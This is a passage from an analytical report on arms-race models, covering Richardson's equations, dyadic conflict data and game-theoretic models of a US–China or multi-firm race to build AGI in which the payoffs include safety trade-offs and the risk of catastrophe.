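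These results depend on k staying the same as rivals are added. If each government divided a fixed amount of alarm among its rivals, k would fall in proportion to 1/(n − 1) and the number of states would make no difference. Martins's argument for states that differ from one another likewise assumes that reactions to additional rivals do not shrink to zero. The two-power standard is a real exception to Richardson's sum, because it did not require Britain to respond to a fifth or sixth navy unless that navy became one of the two strongest.

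Richardson's states also react by rule rather than choosing strategically. He said the equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The states have no payoffs, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma or any other game, and they cannot foresee that their own weapons will provoke more weapons. A government that understood the table might refrain from arming because a fourth state had joined the race. Although the equations are good evidence that a group of states can be unstable even when each pair is stable, they are weak evidence about what any particular government will do.

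### Simulations with more than two states

Later researchers have modeled states that differ from each other. Martins draws every reaction and fatigue coefficient at random from the same distribution. A race between two such states is stable half the time, since reaction is as likely to outweigh fatigue as the reverse. The share of stable races falls as more states join. As long as every state reacts to its rivals by arming more, adding a state can never stabilize an unstable race.

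A third state can also make two rivals arm less. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) adds an "attenuator", such as NATO on a peacekeeping mission, which becomes more involved as the other two states arm and makes them arm less. In one example, the two hostile states would arm without limit if left alone, because their reaction coefficients (0.1) exceed their fatigue coefficients (0.05). With an equally responsive attenuator, their arms rise and fall in an endless cycle. Richardson's equations for two hostile states can't produce a cycle, so a two-player model would miss the possibility that a peacekeeper could cause one, as well as the danger of removing the peacekeeper. Allies may also spend less when their partners spend more.

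It is also easy to apply a rule for two states to a larger model by mistake. Three identical states settle only if fatigue is more than twice as large as reaction, but Beckmann and colleagues write that fatigue need only exceed reaction, which is the rule for two states. In the example they call stable, fatigue is exactly twice as large as reaction, so with any positive base level of arms, the totals would slowly rise forever.

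They do not recommend the equations for practical use. Their simulations often failed to settle, and data from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea contradicted an important prediction of the model. Other modellers have started from different equations. Drmola's *Modelling Multi-actor Security Dilemma* (2016) first reproduces the two-sided Cold War arms race and then extends the model to several powers.

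### One war, counted several times

Statistical studies of conflict often divide the world into *dyads*, or pairs of countries, with one row of data for each pair in each year. This can count a single event several times. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors noted that the five races on his list that ended in war had lasted about five years on average, compared with 20 for the five that petered out. They took this as some support for his theory that war becomes less likely the longer a race goes on. But in their own table, four of the five ended in the same war, the Second World War. The Washington conference also helped to end two of the three races they classified as influenced by arms control.

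The problem grows quickly with the number of countries involved. Twelve countries founded NATO in 1949, which makes 66 pairs, so a dyadic dataset would record 66 new alliances although the governments negotiated one treaty. Treating these as 66 independent pieces of evidence makes the researcher overconfident. It also biases the estimates. Norway and Portugal presumably joined for American protection and not for each other's, but the researcher would be trying to explain a Norwegian–Portuguese alliance from the characteristics of those two countries, and might conclude that distance hardly matters to countries choosing allies.

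In *(Mis)Using Dyadic Data to Analyze Multilateral Events*, Poast (2010) simulated events that each involved many countries, so the true causes were known, and then analysed them as pairs of countries. The estimates were substantially biased. Collecting more pairs would not help, because pairs do not contain the information needed to recover how the whole group decided.

Poast's alternative is to make each possible group of countries a row of data. There are far too many possible groups to include them all, since 12 countries can form 4,083 groups of two or more, and 50 can form more than a quadrillion. Poast therefore keeps the groups that formed an alliance or fought a war and adds a sample of those that did not.

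*Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* indicates how much the first error matters. When the measures of uncertainty accounted for many pairs sharing a member, 67% of statistically significant findings remained significant. This correction does not address the second error, because it leaves the estimates unchanged. Ausderan (2018) addressed that error in *Reassessing the democratic advantage in interstate wars using k-adic datasets* by repeating studies of whether democracies are more likely to win wars. Several results changed once the data treated each war as a single event among all its participants.

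Such datasets cannot settle the dispute between Huntington and his critics, because every arms race in them has two sides by definition. They remain useful for events that involve only two countries. Paul Diehl and Thorin Wright defend pairwise analysis on roughly those grounds, according to the summary *When Dyadic Analysis Is the Right Choice in Conflict Research*. The naval race between Argentina and Chile, which began in 1890, is a good candidate for such an event. It ended in 1902, when the two governments settled their boundary disputes and limited their armaments without needing a third country's signature.

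## Is the two-player game that remains a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

After reducing an arms race to two players, an analyst must still decide what each player wants. Assigning these payoffs is a separate simplification, and it can go wrong even if only two countries could ever build the weapon. The race to build advanced AI is a good test because most recent models of it have two players, usually the United States and China, yet represent it as different games. Some models concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, while others concern *superintelligence*, which would be far better than people at almost all such tasks.

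*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) classifies the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt), arguing that racing is so dangerous that each side would rather hold back if the other did. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it, partly because winning may be worth less than advocates of racing believe.

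Whether racing serves a country's interests depends on the payoffs, and the fact that countries are racing does not prove that it does. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) imagines champions playing chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions have misjudged what would benefit them.

### When the prize outweighs the risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, how fast to develop AGI. Each can keep to a baseline pace, which corresponds to refraining, or accelerate by neglecting safety, which corresponds to arming. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other receives a smaller payoff, B, from adopting the technology later.

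If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of misuse, war or an AI system that nobody controls. One country's expected payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival refrains | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | R = (A + B)/2 | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
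| **Accelerate** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = (A + B)/2 − c |

Suppose that the rival refrains. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c, so it accelerates if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does. Accelerating then brings the same gain, (0.5 − x)(A − B), without any further loss, so it is always the better reply. Both countries also prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration, because R is greater than P by c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the inequality holds, and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is larger than the gain.

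With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the game changes at c = 2.

| c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

Against an accelerating rival, accelerating is worth 2 more than refraining however large c is, so a country will not refrain alone. This follows from the assumption that a single accelerating country causes all of the risk. Abraham and colleagues suggest changing that assumption in future work. Suppose that a second accelerating country adds a cost of e. If e is more than 2 and c is less than 2, the game becomes chicken. If both are more than 2, refraining is the better move whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma.

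The RAND report also covers a race with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Suppose that both countries refrain until one accelerates, and that both then accelerate for good. If they gain nothing from AI before AGI arrives, the report's formula implies that restraint can hold when c is more than 2(1 − p), whereas in a single round c must be more than 2. With c = 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint can hold over many rounds if AGI is less than 50% likely to arrive in each one. The country that accelerates first gets a head start for only one round, but it incurs c in full whenever AGI arrives. If the countries also gain more before AGI arrives by refraining than by both accelerating, restraint can hold at any value of c, provided that AGI is unlikely enough to arrive soon. These results require each country to see how fast the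 other is going.

### How likely would a disaster have to be?

The cost c combines the probability of a disaster with its size. A 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, separates the two. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that builds it alone gets W if it keeps control of the system, and the other side loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, which happens with probability q, each side loses D. If both build, they have equal chances of winning, and their possible gains and losses from the contest itself cancel. The payoffs are:

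- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- R = 0
- P = −qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD

Again, R is greater than P and P is greater than S, so the game depends on whether T is greater than R. It is a stag hunt if building alone is worse than nothing, which means that

q > W/(W + D)

q must be more than 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, more than 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and more than 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

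The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concluded that the loser has no chance to retaliate, so deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is far above 50%. But if the race is a stag hunt, the threat of retaliation is unnecessary, because a government needs only to believe that its rival is not building.

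The loss from being beaten does not appear in the threshold, so a greater fear of losing cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make refraining alone worse, so a country needs more trust before it will refrain.

The argument's weak point is the ratio of D, the harm from a disaster, to W, the value of winning. A reader of the post objected that W might equal or exceed D, because the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values. The post cites AI executives who put q, the chance of disaster, at 10% or more, but those estimates don't measure how any government would weigh extinction against supremacy.

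If disaster is unlikely enough, the race may not be a dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the single-round payoffs T, P, R and S are 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6. This is a deadlock, since two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Over the whole race, however, unsafe players accumulate a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both if the risk is above about 13%, which the single-round payoffs don't show.

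### Can one country reduce the risk by itself?

In the RAND and LessWrong models, a country cannot reduce the danger by refraining while its rival races. It can in the model that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses slows down but can still win, and the risk depends only on the winner's level of safety. This last rule comes from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. A winner that paused has a safe system, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure that Roussel and colleagues chose after reviewing surveys of AI researchers.

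Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss nothing, and that loss of control costs each of them C. At the lowest level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas give a racing state an 82% chance of beating a pausing one. A state's prospects are then:

| Moves | Its chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
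| Both pause | 50% | 0 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| It pauses, the rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises the chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3, so it is worthwhile only if C is less than about 1.6 (19.5/12.3). If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of winning by 24.3 points and the risk of catastrophe by 2.7, so it is worthwhile only if C is more than about 8.9.

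The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.6 and a stag hunt when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, a state does best to pause whatever its rival does. The RAND model has no equivalent of this last case, because a country that refrains alone in that model still bears all of c. The result is only as credible as the assumption that a paused programme could win almost one time in five, which would be false if a moratorium meant stopping work altogether.

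When one state has a lead, the game can be neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same move, and C is 2, the formulas imply that the leader should pause and the laggard should race, whatever the other does. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it has little reason to add to the danger, but the laggard has no real chance of winning unless it cuts corners. Roussel and colleagues call this case "subversion".

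They conclude that competition still dominates but that a moratorium may be closer to serving states' interests than people assume. As evidence, they cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, which show that concern about losing control has grown since 2023. This suggests that governments' estimates of C have risen, but it does not measure C. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions already hold as a separate question.

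### Why a shared disaster might restrain nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, the prospect of a worse disaster does not slow the race at all. Two countries are close to deploying AGI. The one that deploys first pays an investment cost I and, with probability π, gets a safe system worth V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each country D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

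- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. Leading is therefore better than following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If π = 0.8, V = 20, D = 100 and I = 10, the leader can expect −14 and the follower −20. Deploying brings an expected loss, but letting the rival deploy brings a larger one. With π, D and I unchanged, leading beats following once V is above 12.5, but the leader does not expect to break even until V reaches 37.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper end moves to 262.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

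Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits can expect to survive as long as its threat of retaliation deters the other side. The payoff from waiting then does not include D, so D does not cancel out, and a first strike becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive.

In the AI case, however, the comparison leaves out the outcome in which both countries wait. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each, and that if both rush to deploy, each is equally likely to be the leader. With the same numbers, T is −14, R is 0, P is −17 and S is −20, which is a stag hunt. The leader's payoff in the suicide region is always below zero, so a country that was certain its rival would wait would also wait. The cancellation explains why a country that expects its rival to deploy will not wait, but it does not show that mutual waiting would be unstable.

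Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing. Countries in the RAND model choose before the race begins, whereas in Tan's model the race is under way and each country assumes the other is accelerating. But in the RAND model, too, c cancels out of a country's choice once its rival accelerates. Tan also accepts that a leader that knew its rival was far from deployment could again weigh the full risk. Tan places the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region, but does not estimate V, π or D for either country.

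The disaster term stops cancelling if each government believes its own system would be safer. Suppose a country gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Following is now worth −30 instead of −20, so the advantage of leading grows from 6 to 16. A larger D would increase it further, so the governments most worried about disaster have the strongest reason to deploy first.

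### When rivals can respond at once

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, do not assume that it is already too late for restraint. Their model has two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, on a scale where a firm's maximum speed of AI development is 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or *pace*, which means keeping level with safety research.

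A firm's profit grows by a factor that depends on α as its own capability increases, and shrinks by one that depends on β as its rival's does. The equilibria depend on the *effective hazard*, which is the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual risk does:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
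- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The lower cutoff is 0.5 because each firm's profit grows faster by that amount when both race than when both pace. When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms expect to earn more if they both race than if they both pace. This is a deadlock for the firms, not a prisoner's dilemma, although the public might see it differently, since the model counts only the profits that a disaster would destroy. Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt.

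No range of hazards produces a prisoner's dilemma between permanent racing and permanent pacing. Each firm can respond as soon as the other speeds up, so neither can collect the temptation payoff for long. (If firms can hide their progress for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain.)

In one example between the cutoffs, the effective hazard is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe indefinitely. If the rival always races, the leader does slightly better by racing straight away, which is worth 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, than by slowing down, which is worth 0.3396. Above the upper cutoff, the leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that always raced, because the leader's capability determines the risk.

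Faster safety research can also change the game. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.45 whenever AI is ahead of safety. When g is 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, both below the hazard, and pacing becomes the only one of the two strategies that is an equilibrium.

The table compares the assumptions that produce these different results.

| Model | Can both sides refrain? | If the rival races, does refraining reduce the risk? | What a worse disaster can do |
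|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Yes | No | Make mutual restraint an equilibrium |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Yes | No | Make mutual restraint an equilibrium |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if the pausing state still wins | Make restraint the best move whatever the rival does |
| Tan | Not considered | No | Widen the suicide region |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, and each can respond at once | Yes, if the firm that slows down is ahead | Rule out the racing equilibrium |

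Tan's assumptions fit the last weeks of a secret race better than its early years, when governments still have time to react to each other. For a long race with visible progress, Fudenberg and Koh's model is more convincing. The choice of model matters less for a policy of sharing the prize. In the RAND model, the temptation to accelerate shrinks as B approaches A, and Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for a moratorium. Even in Tan's model, giving the follower a quarter of V raises from 12.5 to 25 the value at which a country would deploy first.

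### The same game with more countries

All these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by arguing that few places have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence, but they expect more players would leave less room for a moratorium. Tan expects the cancellation to survive with any number of players, because D appears in every player's payoff. This is true of the choice between leading and following, but the peaceful outcome requires everybody to wait, so with more players it would depend on every other country.

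Abraham and colleagues leave games with more players to future work, and the extension below is original to this report. Suppose n countries are racing to AGI and a lottery decides which gets it first. A cautious country has one ticket and an accelerating country has three. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a similar rule to divide a market among AI developers in proportion to their speed. The winner gets 10 and each of the others gets 2, as before, and if any country accelerates, every country loses c. With two countries, a lone accelerator has three of the four tickets, so x is 0.25 and the game is the same as before.

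If everyone refrains, each country's chance of being first is 1/n. A country that accelerates alone holds 3 of n + 2 tickets, so it gains

8 × [3/(n + 2) − 1/n]

before paying c.

| Countries | Chance of being first if all refrain | Chance if it accelerates alone | Gain from accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 33% | 60% | 2.13 |
| 5 | 20% | 43% | 1.83 |
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 1.2 |

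The gain from accelerating rises slightly with a third country and then falls, because when many countries compete, even one that accelerates will probably lose. A two-player model can therefore misclassify a prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt, or the reverse. If c is 2.05, two countries are in a stag hunt but three are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 1.5, two are in a prisoner's dilemma but ten are in a stag hunt.

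A lower threshold does not make restraint more likely, however. As soon as one country accelerates, all of them pay c, and each of the rest does better by accelerating too. Restraint pays only if every other country refrains. The payoffs to one of three countries when c = 3 show how abrupt the change is:

| How many of the other two refrain | If it refrains | If it accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.67 | 3.80 |
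| One | 0.60 | 2.43 |
| Neither | 0.14 | 1.67 |

A country's payoff for refraining when one rival refrains is far below the midpoint of its payoffs for refraining when neither rival does and when both do, so no sum of two-player games can reproduce this race. Treating the two rivals as a single opponent works better, as long as the columns are "both refrain" and "at least one accelerates". A treaty to refrain between two of the countries does not help them if the third accelerates, because each would get 0.60, compared with 1.67 if all three accelerated.

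These results depend on the RAND assumption that any country's haste endangers every country. Suppose instead, as Roussel and colleagues do, that only the winner's haste matters, and that all countries lose K if the winner accelerated. A lone accelerator among ten countries wins a quarter of the time, so it expects to lose only a quarter of K. The K needed to deter it rises with the number of countries, from 2.67 for two to 3.56 for three and 4.8 for ten. But restraint no longer has to be unanimous. With ten countries and K = 7, a country still does better to refrain when one of the others accelerates, because joining in would make it more likely that an accelerating country wins.

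## How does the number of countries change the incentive to arm?

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, arming is the better move for each country whatever the others do. This is already true with two countries, so adding more cannot by itself make a race harder to stop. If two countries would refrain from arming but ten would not, the payoffs or the rules must have changed along with the number.

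In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) lists three conditions that affect whether countries cooperate: their payoffs, whether they expect to meet again, and how many of them there are. In the models below, the number of countries matters because it affects the other two conditions. It can change how much a country gains by arming, how patient countries must be for repeated play to restrain them, and whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

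### How much a country gains by arming

A state in Zagare's race gains 1 − r/n by arming, where r is the benefit-cost ratio of restraint and n is the number of states. If r stays at 2, this gain rises from 0.33 with three states to 0.6 with five and 0.8 with ten. It approaches 1 as n grows, because each state keeps a smaller share of the benefit from its own restraint.

This is a version of Olson's argument that large groups tend to fail where small ones succeed. Olson reasoned that members weigh the cost of contributing against their own share of the benefit, and an equal share shrinks as the group grows. If a member's share is greater than the cost, it will contribute without any agreement, even if nobody else does. In Zagare's terms, this happens when r/n is greater than 1, which means the group has fewer than r members.

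Suppose that r is 3.5. With three countries, each gets back 1.17 for every unit it puts into restraint, so all three refrain and there is no dilemma. A fourth country lowers the return to 0.875, and all four arm. A fifth raises the gain from arming from 0.125 to 0.3, but all five still arm. In a single round, then, Olson's small and large groups are playing different games. Once a group is large enough to be in a prisoner's dilemma, adding members doesn't change what anyone does.

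The calculation assumes that newcomers share a benefit of fixed size, but some benefits of restraint grow in proportion to the number of countries. If a country stops testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, less fallout reaches everyone, and one country's cleaner air takes nothing away from its neighbours. If r is always two-thirds of n, as it is in Zagare's race, a state gains 1/3 by arming whether there are three states or ten. Each state's payoff from universal restraint, r − 1, rises from 1 with three states to 5.67 with ten.

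Even where the gain from arming grows, its size matters only if arming also has a downside. Without one, a country will arm for a gain of 0.01. Suppose arming brings a penalty of 0.5, perhaps from lost trade or opposition at home. With r fixed at 2, the penalty outweighs the gain for three countries but not for five. A penalty slightly above 1 would outweigh the gain for any number of countries, since arming can never save a country more than the cost of restraint.

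### Races that last many rounds

Countries in a long arms race have to consider how the others will respond, as well as what they gain in one round. Suppose the states in Zagare's race choose whether to arm each round, after seeing what everyone did in the last one. They all refrain until one of them arms, and from the next round on, they all arm forever. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*.

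Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that a state gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A state that always refrains gets r − 1 in every round, which is worth

(r − 1)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (r − 1)/(1 − δ)

A state that arms now benefits from the restraint of the other n − 1 states for one round. It gets r(n − 1)/n, and then 0 in every later round. Refraining is at least as good if

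(r − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ r(n − 1)/n

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1))

With r = 2, the discount factor must be at least 0.25 for three states, 0.44 for ten and 0.49 for a hundred. This minimum never exceeds 1/r, which is 0.5 here. Adding states therefore matters most when there are few of them, and going from three to five raises the minimum more than going from ten to a hundred.

Whether governments meet these thresholds depends partly on how quickly the others notice a breach. Suppose that each government gives next year 90% of the weight it gives this year, and that a secret weapons programme stays hidden for ten years. Each round then lasts ten years, and the discount factor is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 0.35. This is enough to sustain restraint among three countries but not among ten. If the others discovered the programme after seven years, the discount factor would be about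 0.48, which is enough for ten.

The result changes if r does not stay fixed. The table gives the one-round gain from arming and the lowest discount factor that can sustain restraint, under three assumptions about what happens as countries join.

| Countries | r stays at 2 | Each pair keeps the same payoffs | r grows in step with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | gain 0.33, δ at least 0.25 | gain 0.33, δ at least 0.25 | gain 0.33, δ at least 0.25 |
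| 5 | gain 0.60, δ at least 0.38 | gain 0.67, δ at least 0.25 | gain 0.33, δ at least 0.13 |
| 10 | gain 0.80, δ at least 0.44 | gain 1.50, δ at least 0.25 | gain 0.33, δ at least 0.06 |

In the middle column, the race is a sum of two-player games, each with the payoffs from Zagare's race (T = 2/3, R = 1/2, P = 0) regardless of the number of countries. The gain from arming grows faster here than in the other columns, but restraint doesn't require more patience. Each new rival adds 1/6 to what a country gains by arming and 1/2 to what it loses in every later round, so the ratio of gain to loss stays the same. The required discount factor is (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.25 for any number of countries.

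If r is fixed, an analyst who worked out the pairwise matrix for three countries and reused it for ten would conclude that a discount factor of 0.25 was enough to sustain restraint, when ten countries need 0.44. In the last column, the analyst would overestimate the discount factor needed, because restraint gets easier to sustain as countries join.

None of these thresholds reaches 1, so no number of countries is too large if all are patient enough. In the lecture slides *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham show that this holds more generally. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the one-round game, and the players value the future enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which they choose that outcome in every round. The proof uses the grim trigger and works for any finite number of players.

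Fudenberg and Koh use the same threat in their model of two AI firms, where both race for good if either departs from the agreed pace. They prove that, if the hazard stays below a certain ceiling, both firms can keep pace with safety research forever if and only if, at every stage, each prefers this to joint racing. Extending the result to more than two firms would also require explaining why all of them would carry out the threat.

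This gap is serious because the grim trigger punishes everyone. The threat is consistent, since arming is each country's best reply once it expects all the others to arm forever. But a country that arms alone in Zagare's race is a free rider, so the others lose by retaliating together, and with r fixed at 2 they lose more when there are more of them. If all restraint collapsed, each of them would lose a further 0.33 per round in a race of three and 0.8 in a race of ten, where each one's loss from the breach itself is only 0.2. The nine therefore have a good reason to overlook a single breach, and a country that expects them to overlook it will arm. The rise from 0.25 to 0.44 thus probably understates how much harder restraint becomes.

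Under the grim trigger, even an accidental breach ends restraint permanently. Suppose each country has a 1% chance in every round of arming by mistake, or because a new government takes over. Three countries can expect their restraint to last about 34 rounds, but ten can expect only about 10. Restraint could survive some accidents under a more forgiving strategy, but the penalty for deliberate breaches would also be weaker.

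### More teams in a race to build AI

In these models a country either refrains or arms. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each competitor instead chooses how careful to be. The model has n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and each team could be a company or a national programme. Roussel and colleagues took the rule that only the winner's precautions matter from this model.

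Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Dropping all precautions is therefore worth as much as 1 extra unit of capability, and a larger μ means that skill matters more than haste. Each team gets:

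- 1 if it builds a safe AI itself
- 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI
- 0 if there is a disaster

The number e is the *enmity* between teams. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning rather than losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, its AI is now less safe by ε, and this costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

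s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, all the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

The number of teams affects only the downside of taking shortcuts on safety. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be the winner whose shortcuts cause a disaster, so it has less reason to avoid them. For example, if enmity (e) is 0.5 and μ is 2, up to four teams will take every precaution. Adding a fifth lowers every team's safety to 0.8 and creates a 20% chance of disaster, although all five would be better off with complete safety. As in Olson's argument, one more competitor can create a dilemma where there was none. Lower enmity can offset a larger number of teams (n), because the formula depends on e multiplied by n. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 therefore face the same risk as two with an enmity of 1.

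### When teams know their own strength

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every team follows the same rule s(x) and the most capable team always wins. Balancing the gain from cutting safety against its cost now gives

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x))

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line:

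s(x) = x/(e(n − 1) + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble because they would otherwise have little chance, while strong teams can afford to be careful. Call the denominator k. With an enmity of 0.5, k is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so a team with a capability of 1.5 is completely safe against one rival but only half safe against four.

More teams also make the winner stronger on average, since the best of five random draws is usually higher than the best of two. If μ is less than k, no team is completely safe, and the chance of disaster is

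1 − (μ × n)/((n + 1) × k)

If μ is at least k, the chance of disaster is

(1/(n + 1)) × (k/μ)ⁿ

In the second formula, (k/μ)ⁿ is the chance that every team is weak enough to cut corners, and 1/(n + 1) is the average risk when this happens.

Finally, suppose that all capabilities are public and that the best team leads the second-best by Δ. To win, the second-best team would have to lower its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It is willing to let the leader win if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is higher than 1. For example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. Additional teams tend to narrow the gap between the best two, which makes the leader less safe.

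The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when the enmity is 0.5.

| What the teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

In the first and last rows, adding teams never makes the race safer. In the middle row, it makes the race much more dangerous when μ is 2 but slightly safer when μ is 4. Going from two teams to five starts to make the race safer at a μ of about 3.8.

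Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that a weak winner becomes less likely as teams are added. This is right when capability matters a great deal, but not quite right when μ is 4. In that case, going from two teams to five raises the chance that the winner cuts corners from 14% to 24%, because a team needs twice the capability to feel secure. The race is still slightly safer because a winner that cuts corners cuts fewer of them, which lowers its average risk of disaster from 33% to 17%. When μ is 10, the chance that the winner cuts corners also falls, from about 2% to 0.2%.

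A two-player version of this model could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger of a five-team race, although the larger error in the table is an underestimate. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

In the evolutionary model in *To regulate or not*, danger also increases with the number of teams. Teams copy whichever behaviour has been most successful. Those that neglect safety develop AI faster but risk a setback that wipes out all their gains. When the prize is close and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off playing safe if the risk of a setback is above 33%. With two teams in each race, however, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 78%. Between these figures, unsafe behaviour spreads even though it leaves every team worse off.

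Larger races widen this range, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team. Extending the two-team calculation puts the upper limit at about 94% for five teams and 98% for ten. The lower limit stays at 33%, so additional teams do not make recklessness better for the group.

### Dividing the same resources among more competitors

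Armstrong's model leaves out budgets. When two teams merge, the new team gets one random capability like any other, even though it would presumably have twice the money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide a limited budget between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

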